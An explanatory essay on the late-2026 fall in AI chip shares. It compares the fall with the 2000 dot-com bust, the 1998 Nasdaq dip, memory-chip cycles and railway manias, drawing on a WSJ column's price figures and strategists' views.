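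Micron's profits in 2026 look even less typical than those of 2018. Euronews published *Micron posts record results as AI boom drives 15-fold jump in profit* (2026) on 25 June, three days after the SOX set its record. The same day, Lichtenberg's *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (2026) cited observers who thought the results would change how Wall Street priced AI shares for years. By 20 November Micron had lost more than half its value. Of the eight large companies Phillips compared, only Micron had a lower forward P/E than Nvidia, which suggests that investors expected its profits to fall.

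Nvidia is harder to judge because it has never had a boom of this size. Its gross margin has stayed above 70% for several years, longer than a memory maker can usually manage. In early December chip companies traded at about 10 times forecast profit. If they keep 51% of sales as profit, investors were paying about five times forecast sales. If their profit margin fell to 20%, roughly Cisco's in fiscal 2000 by its preferred measure, the same share prices would be about 25 times profit and would look expensive.

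The objection therefore weakens the case that chip shares were cheap in late 2026, but it doesn't make them as vulnerable as Cisco's were in 2000. Cisco's shares could fall 89% because investors stopped paying 150 times profit. Nvidia's P/E of 15 or 18 has much less room to shrink, so its profits would also have to fall a lot for its shares to lose nearly as much from their November level.

### Share prices fell by similar amounts

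On 22 November 2026, James Mackintosh, a columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, compared the two sell-offs. The table gives Mackintosh's figures as reported in Korean by 부산일보's *AI주 급락, 2000년 닷컴버블 붕괴와 닮았다* (2026). The 2000 figures run from the peak to the end of that year.

| | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026, to 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | About 15% | 12% |
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
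| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |

The seven companies fell by an average of 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. The match is partly luck, because it depends on which companies Mackintosh chose and on ending the comparison on 20 November. Nvidia's shares rose by more than a fifth over the next six trading days.

The differences between companies are more informative than the average. Oracle, which had borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, fell much further than in 2000. Cisco fell much less, although it sells equipment to AI data centres. In 2026 investors seem to have punished companies more for depending on debt and a few AI developers than for selling to data centres in general. Intel fits this pattern less well, since its weak forecast accounted for part of its fall.

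Mackintosh concluded that a "mini-bubble" (a steep rise followed by a steep fall) in data centres and their chips had burst. Chip shares had doubled and then lost 43%. Micron had nearly quadrupled in three months before losing over half its value, and CoreWeave had more than quadrupled after its 2025 listing, then fallen back to where it started. The purest example was South Korea, where individual investors bought memory shares with borrowed money between March and June. Mackintosh could not tell whether a larger AI bubble was also deflating, but thought it worryingly plausible.

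The 2000 figures cover only the first nine months of a much longer fall. A US recession began in March 2001, and there was another wave of selling, as Коммерсантъ's *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026) reports from the same column. Cisco's shares lost 77% of their remaining value between the end of 2000 and October 2002. An investor who bought because the shares had already halved did almost as badly as one who had bought at the top.

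The 2026 sell-off has not been accompanied by a recession so far. Mackintosh described how one could develop. Lower share prices would lead companies to invest less in AI, which would hurt equipment makers, power suppliers and their lenders, whose troubles would reduce demand further. Something like this happened in 2001, when businesses cut their investment. But the American economy was still holding up in November, and the largest buyers of chips could keep spending if they chose to.

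Kommersant also reports that the selling in 2026 hit mainly AI companies, while the selling in 2000 hit a wide range of companies. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because financial shares almost held their value in the 2000 bust, so investors outside technology could avoid most of the losses then too.

### If not 2000, then when?

In May 2026 strategists disagreed about which year of the internet boom the AI rally most resembled. Julian Emanuel of Evercore ISI thought it felt "like 1999" because friends and taxi drivers were talking about AI shares. Dan Niles, a fund manager and former chip analyst, compared it to 1997, the third or fourth year of a long construction boom, according to Lichtenberg. Investors who sold in 1997 missed most of the gains, but by late 1999 the peak was only a few months away.

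A fall in chip shares doesn't rule out the comparisons with earlier dates. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology companies, fell about 30% between July and October 1998, then rose more than 250% to its peak in March 2000. Only the 1997–98 comparison predicts that chip shares will soon set new records because the main construction boom is still to come. It holds only if data-centre spending keeps growing strongly through 2027. Amazon and Alphabet said in the autumn that theirs would.

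However, chip shares had already fallen further by November 2026 than the Nasdaq did in 1998, and the hyperscalers had little spare cash flow to pay for faster growth. Analysts at Goldman Sachs had also warned in May that a measure of recent winners' returns had risen 25% in three months, and that the S&P 500 had done poorly after similar surges in mid-1998, late 1999 and late 2021. This suggests that investors would have faced a bad spell even if the market was closer to that of 1998 than 1999.

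Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley rejected comparisons with either year and called the rally "an earnings story", with profits growing across the market. Goldman's figures only partly support this. Forecasts for 2027 profits had risen 8% since January, but they had hardly changed outside AI infrastructure and energy. Because its profit growth depends on one kind of spending, the market has more in common with 2000 than its P/E suggests.

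The memory-chip bust of 1996 is a less dramatic precedent. World chip sales fell by about 9% that year as memory prices collapsed, even though people bought more personal computers than the year before and the internet boom was just beginning. Lango (2026), in *What Micron’s 1995 Crash Exposes About AI Stocks Today*, draws on six chip busts and concludes that chip shares can fall even while demand for AI rises. New factories catching up with demand would be enough, without a recession or a wave of bankruptcies.

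The comparison with earlier memory cycles makes the most specific prediction about timing. Memory profits should drop around 2027 and 2028, when the new Korean and American factories open, and memory makers should suffer more than TSMC or the toolmakers with few rivals. This comparison also fits the low P/Es of late 2026 better than the one with 2000 does. Its weakness is that customers in earlier memory cycles hadn't borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to buy chips. Those debts could turn an ordinary downturn into something closer to 2001. Some in the industry also doubt that the old pattern will return, and in October Vellante (2026) discussed whether memory's cycles were ending in *Micron’s memory boom*.

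People who expect investors to lose money and society to gain usually compare the AI boom to the railways. Morningstar's *Have AI's four horsemen arrived* quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who says the railway manias of the nineteenth century ruined thousands of investors but left behind networks that served industry for a century. Fibre partly fits this pattern. AI chips fit it badly because they will be obsolete within a few years. Only the buildings and power connections, perhaps a third of the spending, could serve later owners for decades.

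In the railway comparison, data-centre owners correspond to the railways and Nvidia to the firms that sold rails and locomotives, which is not the role people usually have in mind for chip makers. A supplier's sales can collapse when construction slows, even if trains run on the track for another hundred years. When American railroad shares eventually beat the market, the gains went to the owners of the track. Those shares did so even as the industry shrank to a tiny fraction of the market, which neither the 2000 bust nor the memory cycle would lead anyone to expect.
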